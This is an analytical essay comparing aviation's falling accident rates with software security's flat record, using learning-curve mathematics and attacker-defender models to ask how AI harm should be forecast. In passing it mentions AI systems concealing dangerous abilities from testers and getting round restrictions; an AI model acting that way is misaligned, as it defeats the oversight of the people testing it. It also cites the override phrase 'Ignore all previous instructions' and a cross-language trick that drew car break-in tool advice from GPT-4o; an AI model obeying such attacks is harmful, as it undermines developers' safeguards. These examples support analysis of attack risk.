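# Do intelligent attackers decide whether a technology gets safer? Aviation, software and forecasts of AI harm

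## The question: two safety records and one proposed explanation

Commercial flying has become about twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Programmers have been fixing software flaws for just as long, but harm from attacks on software has not fallen.

One explanation is that the causes of plane crashes don't change once people understand them, whereas attackers who break into computers look for another way in when a defender closes one. If that is right, whether a technology gets safer depends largely on whether anyone is trying to make it fail.

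The answer matters for forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI). General-purpose AI has only a few years of history, so forecasters have to use trends from older technologies, and aviation and software give very different forecasts. Suppose AI use grows eightfold over thirty years. If AI follows aviation, where harm per use keeps falling as people investigate failures and fix them, a halving every decade would cut harm per use to an eighth, and total harm would end where it began. If AI follows software, where harm per use does not fall although engineers constantly fix flaws, total harm would grow eightfold.

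Forecasts of AI harm draw on both trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, uses cars, aircraft and nuclear power as precedents. It suggests that insurers could help reduce AI losses faster than those industries reduced theirs, because one round of development, deployment and learning in service takes about eight months for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), compared with about 45 years for aeroplanes. By contrast, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare the safety training of AI models to the cat-and-mouse game of computer security. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences.

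### What a forecast borrows

Forecasters who start from the past use a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. Those cases are the reference class, and choosing a different one can change the answer a great deal. Worldwide, a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 2018 and 2022 had about a 1 in 13.7 million chance of dying. In the two groups of countries with the best safety records, the chance was about 1 in 80 million, nearly six times lower.

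Estimating the risk of attacks involves the same choice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattack, starting from a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. It draws this baseline from historical frequencies, using reports by police, government agencies, security vendors and the trade press. Much of this material is two or three years old, which suits the purpose because it predates attackers' wide use of AI.

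A rate also needs a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which harm is counted, such as flights, miles or chatbot queries. Aviation researchers have counted deaths per billion passenger miles and fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Arnold Barnett, the MIT professor behind the figures above, prefers deaths per boarding because it gives a passenger's odds of dying on a flight. Software has no equally natural unit. One could count harm per computer, per user or per dollar that moves online, and the trend could rise by one measure while falling by another.

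Total harm can also rise while harm per use falls. If harm per use halves while use triples, total harm rises by half. The two measures could diverge widely for AI because its use is growing so fast. The leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce.

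### Accidents, attacks and misuse

An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by faults, errors or chance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the standard example of the spacecraft Mariner 1, which was lost because of a missing hyphen. When an AI system is at fault, the accident is usually called a malfunction. For example, a chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and a patient follows it.

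An attack is harm that someone causes on purpose by making a system fail. For example, for 22 months, up to July 2024, users could make OpenAI's leading models ignore developers' standing instructions by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". Misuse is the deliberate use of a working AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages. A user who tricks a model into dropping its safeguards and then uses it to commit fraud has done both. This overlap doesn't change the arithmetic, because adversarial harm includes both attacks on AI systems and misuse.

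Accidents and attacks require different defenses. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) illustrate this in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with a message sent down a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If static garbles the text, the number no longer matches and the receiver knows that something went wrong. But the checksum is useless against a person who wants to alter the message, because he can compute a new one to fit the changed text. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

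That person is becoming an adaptive adversary, an opponent who observes a defence and changes method in response. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) distinguished such opponents, like terrorists or hostile states, from natural and engineering hazards, which they called uncertain hazards. Williams-King and colleagues give a small example of changing method. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to tell them how to break into a car when they asked in English or in Japanese, but it gave them a list of tools when they asked in Japanese for a reply in English.

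Misalignment is hard to place in this scheme. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes it as an AI system knowingly acting against its developers' intent, and separates it from both accidents and misuse. Because no person meant the harm, it seems to belong with malfunctions, the category the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for scenarios in which people lose control of AI. But a system that hid its abilities from testers would be reacting to people's defenses, and in that respect it would be more like a human attacker than a mechanical fault.

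### Satan's computer

The oldest clear statement of the divide is in Anderson and Needham's 1995 paper *Programming Satan's Computer*, which is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify one another. Anderson and Needham asked why people kept getting these protocols wrong, when a protocol may have only two to five messages and one would expect a program that short to be easy to get right. One published protocol had a serious flaw that nobody noticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham had helped design, had one that lasted seventeen.

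The seventeen-year flaw shows the difficulty that a hostile opponent adds. Under Needham's protocol, Alice and Bob prove who they are by exchanging random numbers. Each encrypts a number so that only the other can read it, and returning the number is supposed to show that the sender holds the right key. If Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest, he can decrypt her first message, encrypt it again for Bob and forward it, so that Bob thinks Alice is contacting him. Bob replies with a number of his own, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read it, so he passes it to Alice, who takes it for Charlie's reply, decrypts it and sends the number back encrypted for Charlie. Charlie then returns the number to Bob, who believes he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare the trick to playing postal chess against two grandmasters and relaying each one's moves to the other.

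Static on the line would garble a message, and Alice or Bob would notice. But only someone who wanted the result would assemble this particular sequence of valid messages. The title therefore compares a network in an enemy's hands to a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

Six years later the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, extended the idea by contrasting two imaginary computers. A reliable program has to run on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong at random, as in Murphy's law, while a secure program has to run on Satan's computer, where an intelligent adversary tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again".

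Those last three words go further than the 1995 paper did. Anderson and Needham showed that an opponent can find failures that chance would hardly ever produce. They made no claim about trends, and putting the names of the parties inside the messages was enough to repair the seventeen-year flaw. They also reported that in banking systems and utility meters the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting design and management blunders. One theft from a British bank's customers, for instance, can be explained without a diabolical opponent. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the cash card without tying it to the account number. A thief rewrote the account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and emptied other people's accounts.

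### The argument in four steps

The modern explanation for the two safety records runs as follows.

1. A learning curve, meaning a steady fall in harm per unit of use as experience accumulates, needs causes that stay put. Investigators find a cause, engineers remove it, and nothing takes its place.
2. Adaptive adversaries move. When a defender removes one opportunity, they look for another.
3. So adversarial harm does not follow a learning curve, however many flaws engineers fix.
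4. AI harm is a mixture of malfunction and adversarial harm. The right forecast therefore depends on the adversarial share, the fraction of total expected harm that comes from misuse and attacks.

Accident records test step 1, which requires accident rates to fall because people removed causes. For AI, the absence of attackers may not be enough to make that happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists reasons why gradual learning from accidents, which served older industries well, could fail. Some harms might be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to learn from them. Capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist, and competition may push developers to put speed ahead of safety. AI systems might also conceal dangerous abilities or get round restrictions. Only this last problem involves anything like an opponent, so the others could keep AI accidents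 from declining even if there were no human attackers.

Step 2 calls for evidence about what attackers did after a particular defence went up. Its plainest advocate is Ross Haleliuk, who writes the security industry newsletter Venture in Security. In *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* (2026), he writes that "gravity doesn't learn or change its methods". He argues that a new security control often opens a new path of attack, whereas wearing a seat belt does not cause a new kind of crash. He relies on the experience of people in the trade and gives no counts.

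Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, sharpen this point by showing that a forecast can itself change what happens. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, skips the bottom two because they probably would not work, and carries out the third. The attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. In another example, an attacker who is unsure of his chances picks whatever the experts ranked first, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate. Forecasts have no such effect on whether an earthquake happens. Both examples are hypothetical, so they show that a base rate for attacks can mislead, but not how often it does.

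In his essay, Haleliuk recalls Dug Song, the founder of Duo Security, telling him that a plane crashes the same way only once or maybe twice, while organisations suffer the same breach over and over. Taken literally, this counts against the divide, though people usually hear it as support. An attacker who gets in by the same route every time has had no need to adapt, and the victims have failed to apply a lesson that was already available.

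Step 3 therefore needs its own test. Comparing aviation with software can't provide one, because the two differ in much more than the attackers they face. Haleliuk himself notes that plane crashes are investigated thoroughly because they kill people, whereas most breaches are a nuisance to individuals and a cost of doing business to firms. He also notes that every company's network is different, unlike cars of the same model. Either difference might explain software's record even if intelligent attackers weren't the cause. A better test would compare attacks with accidents within one industry, where the same engineers, regulators and budgets affect both. Barnett's figures already give some reason to doubt step 3, because they include deaths from deliberate attacks on aviation and the combined rate still fell.

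Evidence for step 4 has to come from incident records and from estimates of harms that have not happened yet. The records are limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal misuse of AI is well documented, but it has little systematic data on how common or severe that misuse is.

Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell, a company that makes aircraft electronics, questioned the distinction between chance and malice in 2016 on a mailing list for safety engineers. He wrote that for systems allowed to fail only about once in ten million hours, Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan, because over so many hours chance can produce almost anything an attacker could. He had seen faults in which one component gives conflicting information to several others, a failure that sounds like sabotage, occur several times a minute. It follows that a system properly built to such a standard already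 withstands the attacks that bear on safety, and that if it does not, its safety claims were false.

The one exception Driscoll allowed, coordinated attacks on independent components, is a large one. Engineers reach very low failure rates mostly by duplication. If each of two computers fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. That calculation no longer holds if an attacker can bring down both together. In the same thread, *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, Chris Johnson (2016) added that attackers probe repeatedly and plan for months, and that Murphy would have to be very persistent to match them.

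Driscoll's claim is also about which failures can happen, while the four-step argument is about how often they do. An attacker can arrange at will a coincidence that would happen by chance once in ten million hours. Still, the objection leads to a prediction that step 3 does not. Where engineers already design for extremely rare failures, the defences against those failures should stop most attackers too, and harm from attacks should fall along with harm from accidents.

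## How accident rates fall

According to step 1 of the argument, accidents become rarer because people find their causes and remove them. In aviation, this process repeats after each crash. The country where the plane came down has to investigate, and the investigators identify a cause and recommend a change. Engineers, regulators or airline trainers turn the recommendation into a fix, which then has to reach every operator that could have the same accident.

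In crashes known as controlled flight into terrain, a crew flies a working aircraft into a mountain or the sea. The third generation of jets, introduced from 1980, addressed this with better navigation displays and a system that warns pilots of high ground. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), those jets have had 87% fewer such fatal accidents per flight than the generation before them. The fourth generation, which began with the Airbus A320 in 1988, has flight controls that stop a pilot's commands from taking the plane outside safe limits. Its rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than the third generation's.

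Airbus built most of the newest jets, so it has a reason to credit the aircraft. But newer jets did most of their flying in later decades, when crews were better trained, so the aircraft can't account for the whole difference. Airbus partly credits crew resource management, which trains pilots to share decisions and check one another and became standard practice in the 1980s.

The last stage of the loop is slow because airlines keep planes for decades. The A320, the first fourth-generation jet, entered service in 1988, but its generation still made only 59% of flights in 2025. Over the past ten years, fourth-generation jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the third generation. If the aircraft alone explained that gap, replacing every older jet would halve the overall rate, even if nobody learned anything new about why planes crash.

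### What the loop needs

A fix lowers the accident rate only if the cause would otherwise recur. Causes do recur in aviation, where seven types, such as running off the runway or losing control in flight, account for most accidents. The cause also must not change in response to the fix. A mountain stays where it is after an airline installs terrain alarms, but attackers adapt to defenses.

The loop also needs honest and complete reporting, and aviation's reporting is less complete than its reputation suggests. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade group for over 370 airlines, found that countries had completed only 63% of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023. Lampert (2026), in *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*, reported an IATA executive's estimate that countries publish final reports for only about half of the accidents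 they investigate.

Regions that complete more of their accident reports don't always have lower accident rates. African countries completed 19% of their reports, and African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights over 2021–2025, about seven times the world average. Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States had the best completion rate, 81%, but their airlines' accident rate was also well above average. Airlines can learn from any country's reports, so a missing report harms the whole industry and may harm the country that failed to write it little more than it harms the rest.

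Other industries have done much worse. Romney Duffey of Atomic Energy of Canada collected accident records going back nearly 200 years. In *Managing and Predicting Risk, Safety and Stability in a Challenging World* (2009), he reports that error rates fell with experience in most of them, including coal mining injuries, train derailments and oil spills. He found no clear decline in deaths from medical errors between 1975 and 2005, and he blames work habits, fear of liability and patient confidentiality for discouraging openness. Shipping lost about one vessel per thousand ship-years both in 1800–1950 and in 1972–1997, despite enormous changes in ship design. Hospitals have no opponent who studies each improvement and works around it, so a flat safety record can arise without one. Software's flat record is therefore weaker evidence that attackers are the cause.

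Finally, people have to keep applying the fixes. International standards already call for clear ground beside runways and for structures that break on impact. But IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025. Its director general, Willie Walsh, said rigid obstacles near runways had probably turned survivable accidents into fatal ones.

### The shape of the decline

The simplest formula for a learning curve is exponential decline in time:

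r(t) = r₀ · e^(−bt)

Here r₀ is the starting rate, t is the number of years since the start, and b sets how fast the rate falls. The rate falls by the same percentage every year.

Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold fall. The midpoints of the two periods are 47.5 years apart, so b = ln(39)/47.5 ≈ 0.077, a fall of about 7.4% a year. At that rate the risk halves about every nine years.

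The periods in between, listed by MIT News, show how steady the fall was. The yearly percentages below are calculated from the midpoint of one period to the midpoint of the next.

| Period | Boardings per death | Average yearly fall in risk since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 7.3% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 5.4% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 7.0% |
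| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 10.2% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 7.1% |

Total deaths fell too, although people flew far more. *Flying safer than ever*, by the aviation data company Cirium, gives averages of 680 passengers killed a year in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and about 137 in the five years to 2024.

Airbus's figures leave out sabotage, terrorism, military action and suicide, while Barnett and Reig Torra's include deliberate attacks. Airbus counts 0.39 fatal accidents per million flights in 2005 and 0.09 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year, which is close to the rate of decline for deaths from all causes. The match is rough because the Airbus decline is calculated from only two years. Airbus also left the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, out of the 2025 figure because investigators had not yet settled its cause. Including it would reduce the yearly fall to about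 6%.

Calendar time does not make anyone safer, and many engineers prefer a formula that uses accumulated experience. This is the power law:

r(n) = A · n^(−α)

Here n is the total number of flights or hours so far, A is a constant, and α sets how fast people learn. Every doubling of total experience cuts the rate by the same fraction. The Safety and Reliability Society's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* explains that when engineers plot such a failure rate against total operating time, both on logarithmic axes, the points lie on a straight line with slope −α.

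Flying fits this formula about as well. Interpolating between Airbus's yearly flight counts gives a total of roughly 40 million jet flights by the start of 1973 and 900 million by the middle of 2020. Experience therefore grew about 22-fold while risk fell 39-fold, which implies an α of about 1.2.

When use grows by a steady percentage each year, total experience does too, so the power law becomes an exponential decline in time. This makes it hard to tell the two formulas apart using the airline record. Their predictions differ when growth slows. If airlines keep making about 35 million jet flights a year, the exponential formula predicts that risk will fall to a tenth of its 2020 level over the thirty years after 2020. The power law predicts a fall to only about 40% of that level, because thirty years of flights would double the experience that airlines already had. Both formulas predict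 that risk eventually approaches zero, but under the power law each further halving needs almost twice as much total experience as the last.

Duffey and Saull (2007), in *Risk Prediction for Modern Technological Systems*, proposed a curve that stops falling. They assumed that people learn from their mistakes, so that the failure rate λ falls in proportion to how far it still is above a minimum, λₘ:

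dλ/dε = −k(λ − λₘ)

Here ε is accumulated experience and k is the speed of learning. Solving the equation gives

λ(ε) = λₘ + (λ₀ − λₘ) · e^(−kε)

where λ₀ is the rate at the start. The rate drops quickly at first, then levels off just above λₘ and never crosses it. From then on, total harm grows as fast as use does.

Duffey and Saull put the minimum failure rate at about one per 100,000 to 200,000 hours, drawing on accidents in many industries, including fatal airline crashes. This is far too high for fatal crashes. AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) gives the rate for United States airlines as one fatal accident per 16.3 million flight hours, about 80 times lower than the lowest rate in that range. A lower minimum may still exist. Barnett remarked that one might expect some level of risk that nobody can get below, but that the chance of dying kept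 dropping.

It can also be hard to tell that a technology's accident rate has reached a floor. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, works through a case in which early failures die away and leave a constant failure rate. The average over the whole history keeps falling long after the current rate has stopped, because the bad early years count for less and less. Charts of cumulative averages, which are common in reliability engineering, can therefore keep showing improvement after it has ended.

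### Flattening or noise

The newest airline figures don't show whether the fall in accident rates is slowing. IATA counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024 but above the 2021–2025 average of 1.27. At the average rate, the 38.7 million flights of 2025 would have had 49 accidents, only two fewer than the actual 51. If accidents happen independently, chance alone commonly moves a yearly count near 50 by about seven in either direction.

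Other counts vary more from year to year. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, uses broader criteria. *Latest ICAO aviation safety data reveals need for renewed focus* (ICAO, 2025) reports that the rate rose from 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, as accidents went from 66 to 95. That is a bigger rise than chance usually produces. The Flight Safety Foundation (2026), citing ICAO's figures, reported that the rate then fell to 2.2 in 2025. Although there were fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024, more people were killed, according to *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (ICAO, 2026). By IATA's count, two crashes caused over 77% of the 2025 deaths on board.

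IATA, ICAO and Airbus differ on whether fatal accidents rose or fell from 2024 to 2025. IATA's count rose from seven to eight, while ICAO's fell from ten to four. Airbus's count, which covers only larger Western-built jets and a few others, fell from four to three.

IATA has also changed how it counts accidents. It first put the 2024 rate at 1.13, the figure still given on the European regulator EASA's page *IATA Annual Safety Report 2024*. Under its revised criteria, the rate for that year is now 1.42. Damage above $1 million can still make an event count as an accident, and IATA has not raised that threshold for inflation since 2005. Repairs cost more each year, so milder accidents enter the count and hide some of the real improvement.

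Fatal accidents over five-year periods are a better guide. IATA gives one per 3.5 million flights for 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025, a fall of about 5% a year. If fatal accidents had fallen as fast as Barnett and Reig Torra's death risk, the later figure would have been one per 7 million. The gap could be chance, since there were about 31 fatal accidents in the later period where the faster trend predicts 25, and a count of that size varies by about five at random. Fatal accidents are so rare that even if the pace of improvement halved, the change would take more than a decade to show clearly. The record is consistent with either steady progress or a modest slowdown, and it gives little support to the idea that the accident rate has already reached its minimum.

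### Why accidental software failures should also become rarer

Software doesn't wear out. It fails when an input reaches a mistake in the code, and the mistake stays until a programmer removes it. Accidental failures should therefore meet the loop's conditions, and the mathematics of testing predicts how fast their rate falls.

In the 1980s E. N. Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the chance of the next test failing dropped roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the amount of testing so far. In a program with a single bug, it drops exponentially. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, derived an upper limit on the failure rate that is also proportional to 1/t. They assumed that people keep using the program in the same way, that bugs are independent of one another, and that programmers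 fix each bug the first time it causes a failure.

1. Suppose a bug would cause λ failures per hour of use. The chance that it has stayed hidden for t hours is e^(−λt).
2. A bug can do harm in future only if it is still there, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λ · e^(−λt).
3. This is small for a frequent bug, which somebody has almost certainly found, and small for a very rare one, which hardly ever strikes. It is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t), or about 0.37/t.
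4. A program that began with N bugs therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t).

After 1,000 hours of use and repair, a program that started with 50 bugs will fail on average no more than once every 54 hours. After 10,000 hours, the limit is once every 540 hours.

This is a worst case, and a program might do much better. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, argued that large programs usually stay close to the worst case. The Anderson among them is the co-author of *Programming Satan's Computer*. Their explanation is that the bugs in a large program differ enormously in how often they strike. Suppose that about as many bugs strike between once an hour and once in ten hours as between once in ten hours and once in a hundred, and so on down the scale. The number of bugs near any rate λ is then proportional to k/λ, for some constant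 k. Multiplying by each bug's contribution and adding up gives

E(t) = ∫ λ · (k/λ) · e^(−λt) dλ = k ∫ e^(−λt) dλ ≈ k/t

Testers remove the frequent bugs first, and each further group takes ten times as long as the one before. If all the bugs had caused failures equally often, the failure rate would have fallen exponentially. Adams's measurements match the assumed distribution for the rarer bugs, but among the frequent ones the number of bugs falls more steeply than assumed as the rate rises.

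Anderson (2002) explains in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that ten minutes of testing might reveal a bug that strikes every ten minutes, and a million hours should remove the bugs that strike more often than once in a million hours. This leads to the common rule that engineers have to test for at least 10,000 hours to expect 10,000 hours between failures. Such testing is impractical for the most demanding uses. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, considered a requirement of one failure per billion hours. By their formula, a program with a single bug could need up to 370 million hours of prior use, or about 42,000 years on one machine.

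Delaying repairs raises this curve without changing its shape. If programmers fix a bug only after it has caused d failures, the limit becomes N·d/(e·t). Anderson notes that IBM fixed its mainframe bugs the eighth time users reported them, which would make the limit eight times higher. Doubling the hours of use would still halve it.

So accidental software failures should follow a learning curve, a power law with α = 1, not far from the 1.2 that fits flying. Popular programs should move along this curve quickly, because millions of users run them for far more hours than any test laboratory could. The prediction holds only while the code and its use stay the same. Brady and colleagues point out that new code soon dominates a program's failure rate, and that a second tester often quickly finds important bugs in software that the first had judged reliable. A company that adds features every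 month may therefore see a flat rate of accidental failures, even though its programmers learn from each one.

The derivation also assumes that inputs reach the program at random, in proportion to ordinary use, whereas an attacker chooses his.

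## What changes when an opponent chooses the failure

Unlike chance, attackers look for rare failures, switch to another route when defenders close one, repeat a success on every copy of a system, and work harder when there is more to gain.

### Looking for the rare failure

Anderson's 2002 paper on open and closed systems gives the standard example. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each showing up once in a billion hours of use. Together they make it fail about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker who tries inputs at random needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who has already tested for a million hours will have fixed about 1,000 of them, so the chance that the attacker's bug has been fixed is about 0.1%.

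That testing does equally little to prevent accidents, since the program still fails about every 1,000 hours. But an ordinary user who hits a bug loses some work, and that bug will recur only about once per billion hours of use. An attacker who hits it can record the input and use it to trigger the bug again the same day. Flaws too rare to affect accident statistics can therefore be serious security problems.

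In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson told the story with two characters. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test Windows for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has 10 million hours of testing a year. After a year, Paddy has found one bug. Anderson wrote that Brian would have found 100,000, with a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson's own figures give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes Brian's position worse.

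Both versions assume that all bugs are equally rare. In real programs some are rarer than others, and the failure rate after t hours of testing is about k/t, where k is a constant. An attacker then needs about t/k hours to find a bug, so if a defender tests ten times as long, an attacker must search ten times as long. Harm from this kind of attack stays level only if attackers' total search time grows as fast as defenders' testing time.

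### When both sides find bugs more easily

Anderson applied the same formula to a dispute about open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Publishing the code helps both defenders and attackers find bugs. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* showed that the two effects cancel.

1. Suppose hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find, for everyone.
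2. Then t hours of testing remove only as many bugs as t/λ hours would have removed with the code in view. Someone who could read the code would now find bugs at a rate of k/(t/λ) = λk/t.
3. But the attacker cannot read it either, so each hour of his search is worth only 1/λ of an hour. He finds bugs at a rate of (1/λ) · (λk/t) = k/t, the same as if the code were public.

If λ is 5, for instance, 10,000 hours of testing count as only 2,000, but the attacker needs five hours to do one hour's work.

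The theorem matters beyond open source because AI now makes bugs easier to find for both attackers and defenders, but the gains to each side cancel only after defenders have caught up. Suppose defenders have already tested for 10,000 hours when a new tool makes everyone ten times faster. Attackers can immediately find bugs in a tenth of the time. By the same formula, defenders need another 9,000 hours with the new tool to restore the attackers' old search time.

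The theorem also depends on the same assumptions as k/t, such as independent bugs and immediate repairs. Much of Anderson's paper describes how real systems depart from them.

Repairs are often late. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used published flaws that already had a patch. AI could lengthen the delay. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that AI makes finding bugs cheaper for defenders, who then struggle to check the reports and ship the fixes. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) works through an example in which AI improves attack and defence by the same factor. It concludes that defenders stay ahead only if they get sufficiently better at both finding and patching flaws.

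Bugs are sometimes related, which can help either defenders or attackers. Anderson suggested in 2001 that if half of the security-critical bugs were stack overflows, in which input spills past the memory set aside for it, a new compiler might remove them all. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) extends this idea to families of attacks, where one repair stops a whole family. If each search is equally likely to turn up any of m families, closing all of them takes about m · Hₘ searches, where Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Ten families take about 29 searches, while closing 1,000 attacks one at a time takes about 7,500. Attackers benefited from related flaws in the processors that banks use to protect PINs. These processors had been around for some 20 years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks soon followed, and the technology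 became largely ineffective.

The 0.1% in Anderson's example also depends on different people finding different bugs. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that 12.7% of the vulnerabilities in their data had more than one discoverer. AI seems to be raising that share. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who says the Linux kernel's security list now receives duplicate reports daily, which had never happened before. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

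If two people with similar tools find the same bugs, a defender who searches first has a much better chance of fixing the one an attacker would have used. If he searches late, the attacker probably already has it. But using the same tool doesn't guarantee the same results. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten AI models tried to rediscover 95 vulnerabilities that AI had found. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 84. So an attacker with a different model could still find something the defender had missed.

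### Moving to another route

Suppose a machine has three equally common causes of accidents. Fixing one removes a third of the harm, because the other two don't become more frequent as a result.

Suppose an attacker has three ways into a system, which cost him 10, 12 and 30, and the prize is worth 50. He takes the cheapest and makes 40. If the defender closes it, the attacker takes the next one and makes 38.

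| Causes fixed or routes closed | Accident harm left | Attacker's cheapest route | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 67% | 12 | 38 |
| 2 | 33% | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 0% | none | none |

The first repair removes a third of the accidents but costs the attacker only 2. Attacks keep causing harm until the cheapest remaining route costs more than the prize is worth.

Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled this contest in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. In one version, the attacker has 25 possible routes. The cheapest costs him $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack does $25,000 of damage. A defender who knows these costs closes the 11 cheapest routes, leaves the other 14 open and suffers no attacks. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, attacking is no longer profitable, because the cheapest open route would cost him $26,000.

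Real defenders don't know which routes are cheapest to attack. In the model, a moderately uncertain defender who must decide everything in advance closes 12 routes, and attackers succeed in 2.4% of rounds. If he can add defences later, he does better to close nine at first and see where attackers get in. Attacks then succeed in 6.1% of rounds, but the return on his spending rises from 31% to 53%. Some successful attacks therefore show the defender what to fix, as crashes do in aviation.

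Böhme and Moore's real example is British payment cards. When banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell. Criminals still cloned cards, but used them to withdraw money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in purchases made without the physical card, such as online orders, also rose far more than the banks had forecast. Böhme and Moore give no totals, so the example doesn't show how much of the improvement these other kinds of fraud cancelled.

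Because attackers can move, defenders should also spend their money differently. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found that defenders do best against chance by concentrating resources on priority sites, but against an opponent by spreading them to protect the most vulnerable sites.

An example from Brown and Cox shows why. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the death toll of one plan to 100,000 or of both to 200,000 each. If the attacker simply picks the plan with better odds, the defender should defend only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both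 saves 576,000.

### Using one success everywhere

Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock has to be picked separately. Schneier, in *Class Breaks*, contrasts this with the electronic locks in hotels, where a single design flaw may let an attacker make a card that opens every door. The attacker can also publish software that lets people without the same skill do this. If the locks are online, the attacker may be able to open them all remotely at once.

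Copies of a product share accidental faults too, but the copies rarely fail together. If a million computers run the same program continuously, and a bug makes each of them fail once in a billion hours, one computer will fail about every six weeks. Engineers have time to fix the bug after the first few failures. An attacker who knows about the bug could hit all million computers on the same day.

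Schneier compares ordinary failures to house fires, which hit scattered homes, and this kind of attack to a flood, which hits the whole neighbourhood or nobody. This all-or-nothing pattern makes a record of past harm less useful for forecasting. For example, driverless cars could be safer than human drivers for years before somebody takes control of a whole fleet.

Most types of attack cannot spread this way, however, because they need work on each victim. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, separates these from attacks whose cost barely rises when the attacker doubles the number of targets, such as mass scam emails. Attacks that reach millions of people are hard to hide, so they alert defenders and attract competing criminals. Defenders can use scale too, since one patch repairs every copy of a program whose owner installs it.

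### Effort that follows the reward

Pirates, unlike storms, are more frequent where cargo is valuable. Anderson gives an example from the early 1990s, when the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed Star Trek. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption.

The same calculation can also deter attackers. Herley reasons that an attacker who wants money must expect to gain more than he spends across all attempts, including those that fail. Most internet users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm, which would be hard to explain if every flaw drew a determined attacker. Herley points out that even if there were two million attackers, there would be a thousand users for each one.

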